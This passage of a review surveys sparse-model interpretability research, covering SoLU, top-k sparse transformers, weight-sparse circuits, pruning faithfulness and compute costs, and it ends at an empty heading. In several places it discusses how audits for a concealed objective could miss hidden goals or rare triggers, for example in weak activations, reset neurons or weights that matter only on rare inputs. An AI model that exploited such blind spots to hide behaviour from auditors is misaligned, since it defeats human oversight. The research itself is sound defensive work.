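The LayerNorm step that restored performance probably also restored some superposition. LayerNorm's rescaling can enlarge a pattern that SoLU has just suppressed. The following example compares a concept that uses one neuron with a concept spread over four:

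| Stage | One neuron | Four neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Before SoLU | 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |
| After SoLU | 1.42, 0, 0, 0 | 0.44, −0.06, 0.44, −0.06 |
| After LayerNorm | 1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 | 1, −1, 1, −1 |

The spread-out concept looks minor after SoLU, but LayerNorm restores it to full strength, and overall it is as strong as the other concept. The researchers interpreted activations before LayerNorm, where such patterns are easy to dismiss.

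To check whether this happens in a trained model, one researcher sorted about a thousand examples for a neuron that seemed to respond to "left" and "right", especially for body parts. After LayerNorm, the neuron's weak activations were much more likely to be unrelated to those words. The test was informal, and the researcher knew which examples came from which stage, but the effect was large. Elhage and colleagues conclude that SoLU makes some concepts easier to see but may make others harder to find. They still consider it an improvement because people can understand more neurons than before.

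This trade is less attractive to an auditor looking for a concealed objective, because the most important concepts might be in the weak activations, and a model full of neatly labelled neurons could give false confidence. Elhage and colleagues later warned that their measure is a poor guide to whether a design produces monosemantic neurons, because it considers only strong activations. Barez and colleagues conclude more broadly that constraining one part of a network doesn't remove the incentive to compress information. They see this as a reason to constrain the whole network, for example through weight sparsity.

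### A transformer with eight active neurons per layer

A top-k rule removes weak activations completely, so nothing is left for a later step to enlarge. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, applied one to the MLP layers of a small language model:

MLP(*x*) = *V*_out · TopK(ReLU(*V*_in *x*))

Here *x* is what the layer reads from the residual stream, *V*_in holds the incoming weights and *V*_out holds the outgoing weights. ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Top-k then keeps only the k largest values, so each output is a sum of a few known parts even though the weights are dense. If four neurons have sums of 2, −1, 0.5 and 3, ReLU gives 2, 0, 0.5 and 3, and top-2 leaves 2, 0, 0 and 3. The layer's output is then twice the first neuron's outgoing weights plus three times the fourth's.

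The researchers trained 35 models, one for each combination of seven MLP widths and five settings of *k*. Each model has 5 layers and a residual stream of 256 numbers. The MLP layers have between 1 and 64 times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers, and *k* is 8, 16, 32, 64 or unlimited. They trained every model on about 4.9 billion tokens of TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4.

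Their main model has 8,192 neurons in each MLP layer and keeps 8 active per token. To score its readability, they had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, describe what each of 100 randomly chosen neurons responds to. GPT-4o-mini then used only that description to sort 20 new examples by whether they activate the neuron. The score is the average accuracy across the neurons, and guessing would give 0.5.

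| Model | Neurons per layer | Score | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, smallest | 256 | 0.565 | 0.51–0.61 |
| Dense, same prediction error as the sparse model | 1,024 | 0.605 | 0.55–0.65 |
| Dense, same width as the sparse model | 8,192 | 0.667 | 0.61–0.72 |
| Sparse, *k* = 8 | 8,192 | 0.866 | 0.82–0.91 |

The sparse model scores 0.366 above the guessing level, about three and a half times the equally capable dense model's margin of 0.105. Extra width explains little of this difference, since the dense model of the same width has a raw score of only 0.667.

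The score has a similar weakness to the SoLU test. Strong activations were more likely to be among the examples that GPT-4o-mini had to recognise, so a neuron can score well even if its weak activations are unrelated. The researchers also examined 20 random neurons and found a specific concept for each. One responds to the moral at the end of a story, even at a tenth of its maximum activation. Another responds most strongly to a colon or dash that introduces something surprising, but at a tenth of its maximum it is also active when a princess hears that her brother is tired. So top-k seems to make neurons much more specific without making all of them monosemantic.

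### Twelve neurons for one prediction

Korznikov and colleagues also looked for small circuits. Given the words "Jack was hungry so he went looking for something to", the main model predicts "eat" with 98% probability. They ranked neurons by their effect on that probability and added them to the circuit until the model, with all other MLP neurons set to zero, gave at least 95% of the original probability. This took 11 neurons. In the first layer, some respond to the words "for", "something" and "to". Others in the first two layers represent hunger and the named character. Neurons in the last three layers raise the probability of verbs and of "eat" itself. When the researchers set the hunger neuron to a strongly negative value, "eat" became less likely and unrelated verbs such as "spin" became more likely.

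They repeated the search on 15 more prompts. In 15 of the 16 cases, 50 neurons or fewer were enough, with a median of 12. They then set the circuit's own neurons to zero, to see how much the prediction depended on them. The results varied widely:

| Predicted word | Neurons in the circuit | Probability left after removing them |
|---|---|---|
| mirror | 3 | 91% of the original |
| eat | 11 | 20% |
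| table | 19 | 1% |
| door | 49 | 2% |
| paper | more than 50 | not applicable |

A circuit of three neurons is enough to predict "mirror", but the model can make the prediction almost as well without them, so other neurons must support it too. Someone who studied only that circuit would miss most of the explanation. The researchers' 95% criterion, which they call faithfulness, only tests whether the circuit gives the same answer as the full model.

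The small size of the circuits is also less surprising given how few neurons are active at once. The model has 40,960 MLP neurons, but only 8 per layer are active for each token, so a ten-token prompt involves at most 400 activations. As a check, the researchers removed 11 random neurons and found almost no effect on "eat", but this is a weak comparison because almost all random neurons would have been inactive anyway. They didn't measure circuits in the dense models, so there is no direct evidence that top-k made the circuits smaller. Because the attention layers stay intact, these circuits can't show how the model moves information between words.

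### How much width makes up for sparsity

With 35 models, Korznikov and colleagues could estimate how prediction error depends on width and sparsity. They fitted this formula, where *M* is the number of MLP neurons divided by 256:

error = 1.696 × *M*^(−0.038) × *k*^(−0.015)

Both exponents are negative, so error falls as a layer gets wider or keeps more neurons active. Reducing *k* from 64 to 8 multiplies the error by 8^0.015, or about 1.03. To cancel this 3% increase, the width has to grow by a factor *w* where *w*^0.038 = 8^0.015, so *w* is about 2.3. A layer about 2.3 times as wide can therefore keep one eighth as many neurons active with the same error.

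This estimate is rough. The ends of the 95% intervals for the two exponents give factors from about 1.9 to 3. The formula predicts an error of 1.44 for the main model, but the actual error was 1.466. That difference of nearly 2% is more than half the size of the effect that the extra width is supposed to cancel. All 35 models also used the same random seed, so the researchers can't tell how much the results would vary between training runs.

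The factor of 2.3 is also a comparison between two sparse models. The main model has eight times as many neurons per layer as the dense model with the same error, and it has to calculate all 8,192 activations before it can find the largest eight.

Very wide and very sparse layers also waste neurons. In the widest model with *k* = 8, 22.9% of the neurons were dead, compared with 3.5% in the main model, even though the researchers checked for inactive neurons every 1,000 steps and gave new random weights to any that were active on fewer than about 1 token in 200,000. These resets might erase a neuron that serves only a very rare trigger, whereas an activation penalty wouldn't. The researchers used the resets to avoid waste and didn't test their effect on hidden behaviour.

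The models are also very simple, and their neurons mostly represent surface patterns of language, characters' states and storytelling conventions. The researchers acknowledge that models of this size can't reason abstractly or draw on knowledge of the world. The results therefore don't show whether neurons for long-term aims would be equally easy to label.

### Checking other methods against known neurons

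A sparse model with readable neurons can also be used to test methods for finding features, because the correct features are already known. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on the outputs of one MLP layer to see whether it would recover the layer's neurons. They gave it the correct number of features and the correct *k*. The closest match to each neuron's outgoing weights had an average cosine similarity of only 0.465, where 1 means identical directions and 0 means unrelated ones. A transcoder, which learns to predict a layer's outputs from its inputs, reached 0.709. A method trained only on a layer's outputs may therefore fail to recover its readable parts, even when each output is the sum of only a few of them.

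In a second experiment, the researchers trained a dense layer of 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse layer of 8,192. Each dense neuron drew most of its activity from about 150 sparse neurons. One dense neuron combined body parts, time expressions and two other unrelated patterns. Sparse neurons that were often active together tended to be combined in the same dense neurons. This supports the idea that neurons can become polysemantic when a layer has too few of them to represent each concept separately. It doesn't prove that ordinary models become polysemantic for the same reason, because the researchers chose to compress a sparse layer.

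### Combining sparse activations with sparse weights

OpenAI's weight-sparse models use a much milder limit on activations. Gao and colleagues varied activation sparsity while holding the number of nonzero weights and the total number of weights constant. They found that sparser activations help only up to a point, beyond which other settings gave models with both lower prediction error and smaller circuits.

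Sparse weights also reduce the need for sparse activations. Gao and colleagues found that they could leave more units active without making them polysemantic, probably because a unit with few incoming connections can't easily respond to many unrelated things, however often it is active.

The two projects therefore impose similar sparsity, the first on activations and the second mainly on weights. In the main model of Korznikov and colleagues, about 1 in 1,000 MLP neurons is active on each token, and the weights are dense. In the sparsest models of Gao and colleagues, about 1 in 1,000 weights is nonzero, as are up to a quarter of the activations. It is hard to say which approach gives the more readable model, because the projects measure circuits differently. Korznikov and colleagues find a circuit for one prompt and count only MLP neurons, while Gao and colleagues find a circuit for a whole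 task and include the attention layers. A 12-neuron circuit from the first project may leave out more of the computation than a 12-node circuit from the second.

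## Do the small circuits show what the model really computes?

Pruned circuits can be unfaithful, meaning they work differently from the full model. The most direct evidence of this in weight-sparse models comes from jacob_drori, who in February 2026 repeated the main experiments of Gao and colleagues using small models trained on English stories.

### How pruning can build a mechanism of its own

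Pruning a model with thousands of nodes could produce any of an enormous number of circuits, and some of them may do the task by chance.

Suppose four nodes influence whether a model writes "she" or "he". On a prompt about a woman, they add 5, −5, 1 and 1 to the score for "she", and on a prompt about a man, all four signs flip. The first two nodes always cancel, so the full model's score of 2 comes from the last two. But a circuit with only the first node scores 5. It gets every prompt right with one node, and by a wider margin than the full model, so pruning will select it. Anyone who reads this circuit will wrongly conclude that the first node determines the pronoun.

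jacob_drori points out that similar searches have found sets of nodes that do well on image tasks even in networks with random weights, which haven't learned anything.

The replication used models with two layers, in which between 1 in 64 and 1 in 500 weights were nonzero, and a dense model for comparison. There were three tasks:

- **Pronouns:** choose "he" or "she" for a named character, as in "when leo ran to the beach, he".
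- **Two characters:** choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names, as in "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him".
- **Questions:** decide whether a sentence ends in a question mark or a full stop.

The sparse models had clearly smaller circuits on the first two tasks, but on the question task, one of the three sparse models had no such advantage. The models had between 0.5 and 1.4 million nonzero weights and weren't matched for size, so these results only roughly confirm the original finding. The circuits also looked easy to interpret, which makes the failures that jacob_drori found next more worrying.

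### A circuit for a task the model never learned

jacob_drori changed the pronoun task so that the right next word was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. The correct continuation of "when rita went to the woods," was now "when". No story is written like this, and the model had no reason to learn it. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" word a typical probability of more than 95%.

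The real pronoun task needs about 10 nodes for a similar result, so the nonsense task was harder, but 30 nodes is still a small circuit. Finding a small circuit by pruning is therefore weak evidence, on its own, that a model has a suspected behaviour.

### Missing attention and changed meanings

The circuit for the real pronoun task was wrong in a different way. In the full model, an attention head at the last token attends strongly to the character's name. The circuit contains none of that head's queries or keys, so every token gets an equal share of attention. The circuit still works because it includes the head's values, which are large at names and close to zero elsewhere.

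For example, suppose there are seven tokens and the value is 7 at the name and 0 at the others. If the full model gives the name 90% of its attention, the head outputs 6.3. If the head spreads its attention equally, it outputs 1, which is weaker but has the right sign. The circuit therefore gets the pronoun right but leaves out the step in which the full model finds the name.

jacob_drori also compared the activations of individual nodes before and after pruning. Three of them had changed their meaning:

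| Node | In the pruned model | In the full model |
|---|---|---|
| First-layer node, two-character task | Negative on female names | Positive on male names |
| Attention output, two-character task | At the last token, positive only if the first character is female | At the last token, doesn't depend on the first character |
| MLP output, question task | Negative on questions, near zero otherwise | At the last token, doesn't distinguish questions from statements |

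The first change is fairly mild, since the node still has something to do with gender. The other two are more serious because, in the full model, those nodes don't carry the information they supply in the circuit, so they can't play the same role there.

### The right answers from the wrong rule

An unfaithful circuit might still be useful if it predicted what the model does on new prompts. jacob_drori tested this with the two-character task. All the prompts used for pruning had one male and one female character, so two rules give the same answers:

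- choose the pronoun that matches the first character
- choose the pronoun that doesn't match the second character

The rules disagree when both characters have the same gender. In "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun 89% of the time on mixed-gender prompts and 81% on same-gender prompts, so it must mostly use something like the first rule.

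jacob_drori pruned this model 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 of the runs reached the target error. Many of the resulting circuits gave the right pronoun almost no probability on same-gender prompts, which means they had only the second rule. The settings were the same in every run, so chance decided which explanation a researcher would have seen.

Adding same-gender prompts to the pruning data would probably rule out these bad circuits. But a researcher would only think of adding them after noticing that the original prompts were ambiguous, which could be hard with a less familiar behaviour.

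Some circuits pass this kind of test. For example, Gao and colleagues' bracket-counting circuit predicted the unpruned model's mistakes. But one circuit's success doesn't show that other circuits produced by the same method would pass too.

### The normalisation loophole

Normalisation can also let a pruned circuit get good results with too few nodes. Deleting nodes reduces the magnitude of the residual stream, so the last normalisation step divides it by a smaller number and amplifies what remains.

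Here is an example with a residual stream of four numbers, where the first number favours the right answer. In the full model, eight nodes each add 0.5 to the first number and other nodes set the remaining three, giving 4, 8, 8, 0, with a root mean square of 6. The circuit keeps one of the eight nodes and drops all the rest, so its list is 0.5, 0, 0, 0, with a root mean square of 0.25.

| | First number | Divided by | Result |
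|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 4 | 6 | 0.67 |
| Circuit | 0.5 | 0.25 | 2 |
| Circuit, using the full model's divisor | 0.5 | 6 | 0.08 |

The circuit has an eighth of the full model's evidence for the right answer but is three times as confident. When jacob_drori made the pruned models use the full model's divisor, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same error.

Fixing the divisor didn't fully solve the problem. The resulting circuits did better on same-gender prompts in the model with a residual stream of 3,072 numbers but, to jacob_drori's surprise, worse in a smaller model. The pruning settings may have suited one model better than the other, since all 100 runs for a model and task used the same settings.

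The loophole can also distort comparisons between dense and sparse models. Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, studied image-recognition transformers with 70% or 90% of their weights removed after ordinary training. For each of 100 image classes, Zhang searched for the circuit that determines whether the model assigns an image to that class. The search rewarded circuits for matching the model's classifications, including its mistakes, and never let normalisation divide by less than it did in the full model.

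Zhang measured how well circuits agreed with their models on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Without the limit on normalisation, agreement fell from 0.78 to 0.63 for the dense model's circuits, but only from 0.74 to about 0.7 for circuits from models with 90% of their weights removed. Comparing circuits at equal agreement without the limit therefore makes the sparser models' circuits look smaller than they should. With the limit, the dense model's circuits used 15.0% of its nodes on average, and the pruned models' circuits used 15.6% to 15.9%. The pruned circuits contained 3 to 9 times fewer weights, but only because weights were missing throughout those models.

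This is a reason to be cautious about the sixteenfold difference that Gao and colleagues reported, which counts edges and comes from a method without such a limit. It doesn't refute their result. Zhang suggests that a network trained with sparse weights can organise its computation around them, whereas pruning a network after training removes weights from a computation that is already organised. The smaller node counts in jacob_drori's sparse models fit this, although that comparison also left normalisation free.

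### Is the pruning at fault, or the sparse training?

jacob_drori blames the pruning, and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is promising. This seems right as far as it goes. A model could be easy to understand even if one method of extracting circuits from it is unreliable. But circuit size after pruning is also the main measurement behind the claim that sparse models are easier to inspect. The comparison with dense models could survive if pruning flatters both kinds equally, and Zhang's results show that it may not. jacob_drori therefore proposes finding a better measure of faithfulness, pruning with it, and checking whether sparse models still have smaller circuits.

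That measure is hard to find. jacob_drori ranked nodes by how much the full model's error rose when each was deleted, then counted how many of the top 20 were in the circuit. Every circuit scored poorly. But many of the missing nodes were active almost everywhere and had no obvious meaning. They may just keep activations in their normal range, in which case a circuit could reasonably leave them out.

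Some of the failures may also come from how jacob_drori handled deleted nodes. Gao and colleagues freeze them at their average activation, but jacob_drori chose early on to set them to zero because this usually gave much smaller circuits. jacob_drori now thinks averages might have given more faithful circuits, though this would have taken about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. A commenter on the post, however, reported generally getting smaller circuits with averages. It is therefore unclear how often Gao and colleagues' circuits fail in the same ways.

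### What Gao and colleagues concede

Gao and colleagues write in their original paper that their circuits are "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing", a stricter test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022.

Activations with the same supposed meaning should be interchangeable. If a neuron is said to be above 1 whenever a variable holds text, then replacing a value of 1.5 with 3 shouldn't affect the model's performance, as long as 3 is a value the neuron normally takes. Gao and colleagues tried something similar by allowing each node in a circuit only two values, which often worked but not for every task. Some nodes legitimately need more than two. For example, one node in the bracket task has different values outside a list, inside a list and inside a nested list. Among models of the same total size, those with more nonzero weights generally worked better with two-valued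 nodes, even though their circuits were larger. Making weights sparser therefore simplifies the connections between nodes, but not necessarily what each node represents.

The second requirement is that any node outside the circuit can take any value it had during training without changing the result. Freezing those nodes at their averages is a much easier test to pass. Suppose a node outside the circuit is always either 3 or −3, with an average of 0, and its value is added directly to the score. Freezing it at 0 adds nothing to the score, but setting it to −3 would make the answer wrong if the circuit had been right by a margin of 2. In the full model, some other node may cancel the −3, and a complete explanation would have to include both nodes. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found this requirement alone much harder to meet than their own test.

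They still think using averages does limited harm. Unusual combinations of activations should hurt performance much more often than they help, so the method is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is. They also point out that deleting the circuit ruins performance.

Pruning searches for combinations of deletions that help, so it may find even rare ones. This weakens the argument about unusual combinations, which would be convincing if researchers chose the nodes to delete at random. The deletion test also doesn't show why the circuit's nodes matter, only that they do.

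Freezing nodes at their average activation over all the training data does have an advantage over another common method, which replaces a node's activation with its value from the paired prompt. In one of the Python tasks, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name. Swapping activations between them leaves the name unchanged, so the method misses the part of the circuit that copies it. Freezing nodes at the average removes the name, which shows that the model needs it.

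### Letting an adversary choose what to switch off

A comment under jacob_drori's post proposes a different remedy. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and an optimisation procedure, called the adversary, chooses which of the others to switch off to maximise the error. In the example with contributions of 5, −5, 1 and 1, a circuit made of the first node alone would fail, because the adversary would leave the −5 on and switch off the last two, bringing the score to 0. According to the comment, this also removes the need to fix the normalisation.

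In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) tested the idea on a dense language model with 67 million parameters. They split its weight matrices into about 10,000 simple parts and looked for the parts that make the model continue "The princess lost" with "her". The full model gives "her" a probability of 0.586.

| How they found the circuit | Parts | Probability with the other parts off | Probability against an adversary |
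|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pruning | 6 | 0.895 | below 0.0005 |
| Pruning against random and adversarial choices | 150 | 1.000 | 0.443 |

Four of the circuit's six parts pass on to the next token the information that a princess is female, and the other two detect the verb and make a pronoun more likely. The circuit also works when "lady" replaces "princess". But it does better than the full model, a sign that it may leave out some of what the model computes. Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the six parts are enough to produce "her", but not to suppress other parts of the model that favour different words.

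The six-part explanation is true but very incomplete. Its parts match the strongest pathways in the larger circuit almost exactly, but even the 150-part circuit misses something, because its probability could still be lowered to 0.443 by the adversary. Switching off random selections of parts during pruning didn't solve the problem, since it produced a 14-part circuit whose probability also fell below 0.0005 against the adversary.

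Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem probably affects any method that searches for circuits without an adversary, which would include the pruning used on weight-sparse models. Their model was dense, so the result doesn't show how much a sparse model's circuits would grow. A sparse model has few connections, so an adversary may have fewer outside nodes to exploit.

An adversary can also be too strong, combining tiny, irrelevant effects until they break a circuit that most people would accept as correct. The comment suggests making it choose one set of nodes for a whole batch of prompts, so that it can't tailor the choice to each one. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying rule for how much resistance to require, but they suggest considering which parts someone might realistically want to switch off.

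### Describing one weight at a time

Another way to avoid misleading circuits is to test weights inside the full model. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) delete a single weight, leave the rest intact, and see where the model's predictions change in ordinary text, rather than on one task. Because the rest of the model still runs, the weight can't take on a new role, as a node in a pruned model can. But two weights that back each other up could both seem unimportant in this test.

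A language model then examines the places where the deletion had most effect and writes up to 100 short rules, in Python, for when the weight matters. A rule might be "the current token is a number". Three measurements decide whether a rule is good enough:

- **Recovery** is the share of the damage that disappears when the weight is put back only where the rule applies.
- **Inverse** is the share that disappears when the weight is put back only where the rule does not apply.
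- **Coverage** is the fraction of tokens to which the rule applies.

Suppose the model's prediction error is 2.3400, and deleting the weight raises it to 2.3410. Putting the weight back only at numbers lowers the error to 2.3401, which removes nine tenths of the damage, so recovery is 0.9. Putting it back everywhere except at numbers gives 2.3408, so inverse is 0.2. The rule's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse:

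score = min(0.9, 1 − 0.2) = 0.8

A rule passes if it scores at least 0.75 and covers no more than half of the tokens. Without the limit on coverage, a rule that always applies would get a perfect score while explaining nothing. A rule that applies to a random half of the tokens would score only about 0.5. One weight in Gao and colleagues' model has a nearly perfect rule, which is that it matters at the words "import" and "from". Restoring the weight only at those words repairs essentially all the damage from removing it.

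Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested samples of nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models: the Python model of Gao and colleagues, a sparse and a dense model from jacob_drori, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model. They report three pass rates. The first uses the text the language model saw when it wrote the rule, the second uses one sample of new text, and the third, which they call robust, uses ten further samples. A weight counts as a robust pass only if its average score is both high enough and clearly better than an uninformative rule's.

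| Model | Same text | One new sample | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues, sparse | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| jacob_drori, sparse | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| jacob_drori, dense | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, dense | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The robust rates are the best to quote because they depend least on a lucky choice of text. The paper's abstract gives 12–31% for sparse models, which doesn't match any of the three measures. The conference version, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives the rates for one new sample, which are 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones.

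The sparse models' relative advantage grows as the tests get stricter. Between jacob_drori's two models, it rises from less than twofold on the new sample to more than sixfold on the robust measure. This is partly because individual weights in the dense models seldom have much effect, which makes it harder to tell a real pattern from noise. But sparse models also did better when Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim compared weights with similar effects.

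The exact percentages are rough, because changing the language model that writes the rules moved some of them by up to about 30 percentage points. The order of the four models stayed the same. The results are good evidence that weights in sparse models are easier to describe, but much weaker evidence about how many of those weights people could eventually describe.

### What the rules leave out

About 85% of the sampled weights in one sparse model and 90% in the other have no rule that passes the robust test. Some of these weights may have a simple purpose that the rules can't express. The rules can check nearby tokens, but they can't easily test whether a phrase refers to a person or keep track of something across a long prompt.

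Whether a weight seems explained can depend on how much context the rules describing it can use. One weight in the quotation circuit helps stop the model from closing a string too early. When rules could use only the current token, the best one scored −0.98, because a quotation mark looks the same whether it opens or closes a string. When rules could also use up to eight earlier tokens, the best one scored 0.83, with no change to the model.

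Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim examined a neuron in jacob_drori's sparse model that seems to detect verbs of speech, such as "whispered" and "announced". Of its 86 nonzero input weights, 66 had effects too small to distinguish from noise. The other 20 have more varied roles than the neuron's label suggests. Some respond to verbs of speech, but others reduce the neuron's activation at words such as "thought" and "believed", and several depend on punctuation. Not all of the 20 had a rule that passed testing.

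Even a good rule describes only when a weight matters. Fully explaining the "import" weight would still require working out what it contributes at those words and how later layers use it. The tests also used new text of the same kind as the original sample. A weight that matters only on a rare input missing from that text would appear to do nothing and would get no useful rule. This is a serious gap for anyone looking for a concealed goal.

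## What does sparsity cost in capability and computing power?

Gao and colleagues estimate that a weight-sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power to train and run as an equally capable dense model. But other researchers use sparsity to reduce the computing power that models need. They usually set far fewer weights to zero, or place the zeros where a chip can skip them. They rarely check whether the resulting models are easier to read.

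### The trade-off curve

Gao and colleagues measure their models' capability by the error in predicting Python code. They measure interpretability by the typical number of edges in a pruned circuit, averaged over the 20 tasks. Lower numbers are better on both measures. The models in this comparison have from 0.9 million to 14.8 million nonzero weights.

Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number of weights fixed shrinks circuits but makes predictions worse. Widening the model while keeping the number of nonzero weights fixed shrinks circuits and improves predictions. For example, a million nonzero weights shared among 10,000 neurons gives each neuron an average of 100, while sharing them among 100,000 neurons gives each only 10. The wider model can do anything the narrower one can, because the extra neurons can go unused. It also allows more arrangements of the same number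 of connections. There are 6 ways to place two connections in four positions, but 28 ways to place them in eight.

So extra width improves the trade-off, but it does so by adding zeros, and today's chips spend time on zeros too.

Even with wider models, Gao and colleagues had trouble preserving interpretability beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in November 2026. Longer training, the usual way to improve a weak model, lowered the prediction error but generally made the circuits larger.

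Leaving some parts dense may help. jacob_drori's sparse model has a dense output layer, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim report that this gives a better trade-off than making the whole model sparse.

### Why chips are slow with scattered zeros

Neural networks spend most of their time multiplying matrices, and graphics chips are built to do this in blocks:

1. The chip copies a solid block of numbers from its main memory into a small, fast memory next to its arithmetic units.
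2. Specialised units called tensor cores multiply whole blocks, producing up to 128 by 256 results at a time.
3. The chip writes the results back to main memory.

A block of 128 by 256 weights contains 32,768 numbers. If 1 in 1,000 is nonzero, only about 33 are nonzero in the whole block. The chip can process the whole block, but almost all of that work is wasted. It can instead fetch the 33 weights one by one, but then it can't copy in bulk or use the tensor cores. On Nvidia's H100 chip, the tensor cores can perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while all the other units together can perform only about 60 trillion.

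The tensor cores are therefore about 16 times faster, so skipping zeros should save time once fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. But Gao and colleagues found that it saved time only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers is slow. If the time kept falling in proportion to the number of nonzero weights, a model with 1 in 1,000 weights nonzero would run about ten times faster than with dense multiplication, though it needs only a thousandth of the arithmetic.

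Some chips can also use a pattern called 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. The chip stores and multiplies only the other two, so it runs at most twice as fast. Gao and colleagues generally gained less than that, partly because finding and packing the zeros takes time. The pattern also does little for a very sparse model, because with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, the chip would still process about 500 weights for each nonzero one.

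A chip designed for scattered weights would do better, but it would need wiring to carry any number in memory to any arithmetic unit. That wiring takes up space that a dense chip can use for arithmetic. Gao and colleagues conclude that weight-sparse models can never be as efficient as dense ones.

### Why training stays expensive

Even with software that skips zeros perfectly, training would still involve a lot of dense computation. For each weight matrix, a training step needs three multiplications of about the same size: one to calculate the layer's output, one to pass the error back to the previous layer, and one to calculate the gradient for every weight. The first two use the sparse weights and could skip the zeros. The third multiplies activations by error signals, and it has to cover the zeroed weights too, because the top-k rule uses their gradients to determine which of them return.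 Even if the first two multiplications took no time, training would be at most three times faster.

The optimiser also uses memory, even for weights that are zero. AdamW stores two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of its squared gradient. A model with a billion weights therefore needs two billion stored averages, even if only a million of the weights are nonzero. When Gao and colleagues kept only the most important averages, training got worse.

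Starting with a dense model also takes a lot of computing power. If the share of nonzero weights falls steadily from 100% to almost zero over the first half of training, it averages about 25% over the whole run. Skipping every multiplication by a zero weight would then save at most about three quarters of the arithmetic.

Gao and colleagues believe these problems can be solved. For example, it might be enough to update the choice of connections occasionally during training, and in some tests a much faster switch from dense to sparse gave similar results. They prioritized quick experiments over efficient code, so part of the 100- to 1,000-fold increase in computing power comes from their software and training method. But they doubt they can make the models much larger without further work on efficiency.

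### The penalty in years

One way to picture the penalty is to ask how long it takes for computing power to grow by the same factor. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (October 2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing about 2.5-fold a year. At that rate:

years = ln(penalty) / ln(2.5)

A 100-fold penalty equals about 5 years of growth, and a 1,000-fold penalty about 7.5 years. These figures depend heavily on the growth rate. *When Data Is Scarce* (Wu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) cites an older Epoch AI estimate that the computing power used to train leading models was growing by a factor of four to five a year. At a factor of 4.5 a year, the same penalties equal about 3 and 4.6 years of growth.

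These figures describe how far sparse models lag behind dense ones, not when they will catch up, because developers of dense models will have the extra computing power too. The conversion also assumes that the penalty is the same for large models as for the small Python models in the experiments, and nobody knows whether it is. Chip makers may also continue to add most of their new speed to the tensor cores, which sparse models can't use well.

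### Sparse training that aims to save computing power

Researchers who want cheaper models usually remove a much smaller share of the weights. Jin, Humayun and colleagues (2025), in *The Journey Matters*, tested more than 80 ways of removing weights during training, ending with 20% to 80% zeros. They found that a standard formula for the error of dense models also works for sparse ones if it uses the average number of weights over the course of training:

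error = *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β* + *E*

Here *N* is the average number of nonzero weights during training, *D* is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants fitted to the results. For example, a model that has 100 million nonzero weights for the first half of its training and 50 million for the second half should do about as well as a dense model with 75 million. It also takes less computing power to run after training, because only 50 million nonzero weights remain.

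At these levels, sparse training gives the same quality as dense training for the same amount of computation, if you count only the computation on nonzero weights, as Jin and colleagues did. Their software still multiplied by the zeros, so the saving was theoretical.

The formula can't hold at the sparsity Gao and colleagues use. About 25% of their models' weights are nonzero, averaged over training, so by the formula these models should match dense models a quarter of their size. That would be roughly a fourfold penalty, far less than the 100- to 1,000-fold penalty they report.

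Wu and colleagues studied training on scarce data, where a model sees the same text up to 16 times. In 500 training runs, sparse models could keep learning from repeated text for longer than dense ones. The formula they fitted predicts the lowest error when about 45% to 50% of a model's weights are zero. It also predicts that models with 60% to 75% zeros can match the best dense model with 8 to 10 times less computation. With 1.3 billion tokens of text, for example, a model with 0.68 billion nonzero weights should match a dense one with 2.6 billion.

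About 60% of that sparse model's weights are zeros, so a chip that can't skip them does 2.5 times as much work as the nonzero weights require. On such a chip, an eightfold saving in nonzero operations would shrink to about threefold. Wu and colleagues report results both with and without the zeros counted, because sparse software often runs slower than the ideal. Their training method also replaces removed connections with random new ones, so it doesn't need gradients for all the zeroed weights.

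### Sparse activations that save time on real chips

Sparse activations have already saved computing power. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues (2026) added a mild L1 penalty to the activations of MLP neurons and wrote software to skip the inactive ones. In a model with 1.5 billion weights, the average number of active neurons per layer fell from 911 to fewer than 30, out of 5,632. Average accuracy on seven reasoning tests fell only from 46.4% to 46.2%.

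The benefits grew with model size. A sparse model with 2 billion weights ran 20.5% faster and trained 21.9% faster than its dense counterpart, while one with 0.5 billion trained slightly slower. The larger model also had fewer active neurons on average, 24 compared with 39. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* (Szatkowski, Będkowski and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that larger models can tolerate sparser activations.

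The gain is only 20%, even though more than 99% of the neurons are inactive, because the chip has to do part of the calculation for every neuron to determine which ones are inactive. The attention layers also require as much computation as before.

### Are the efficient models easier to read?

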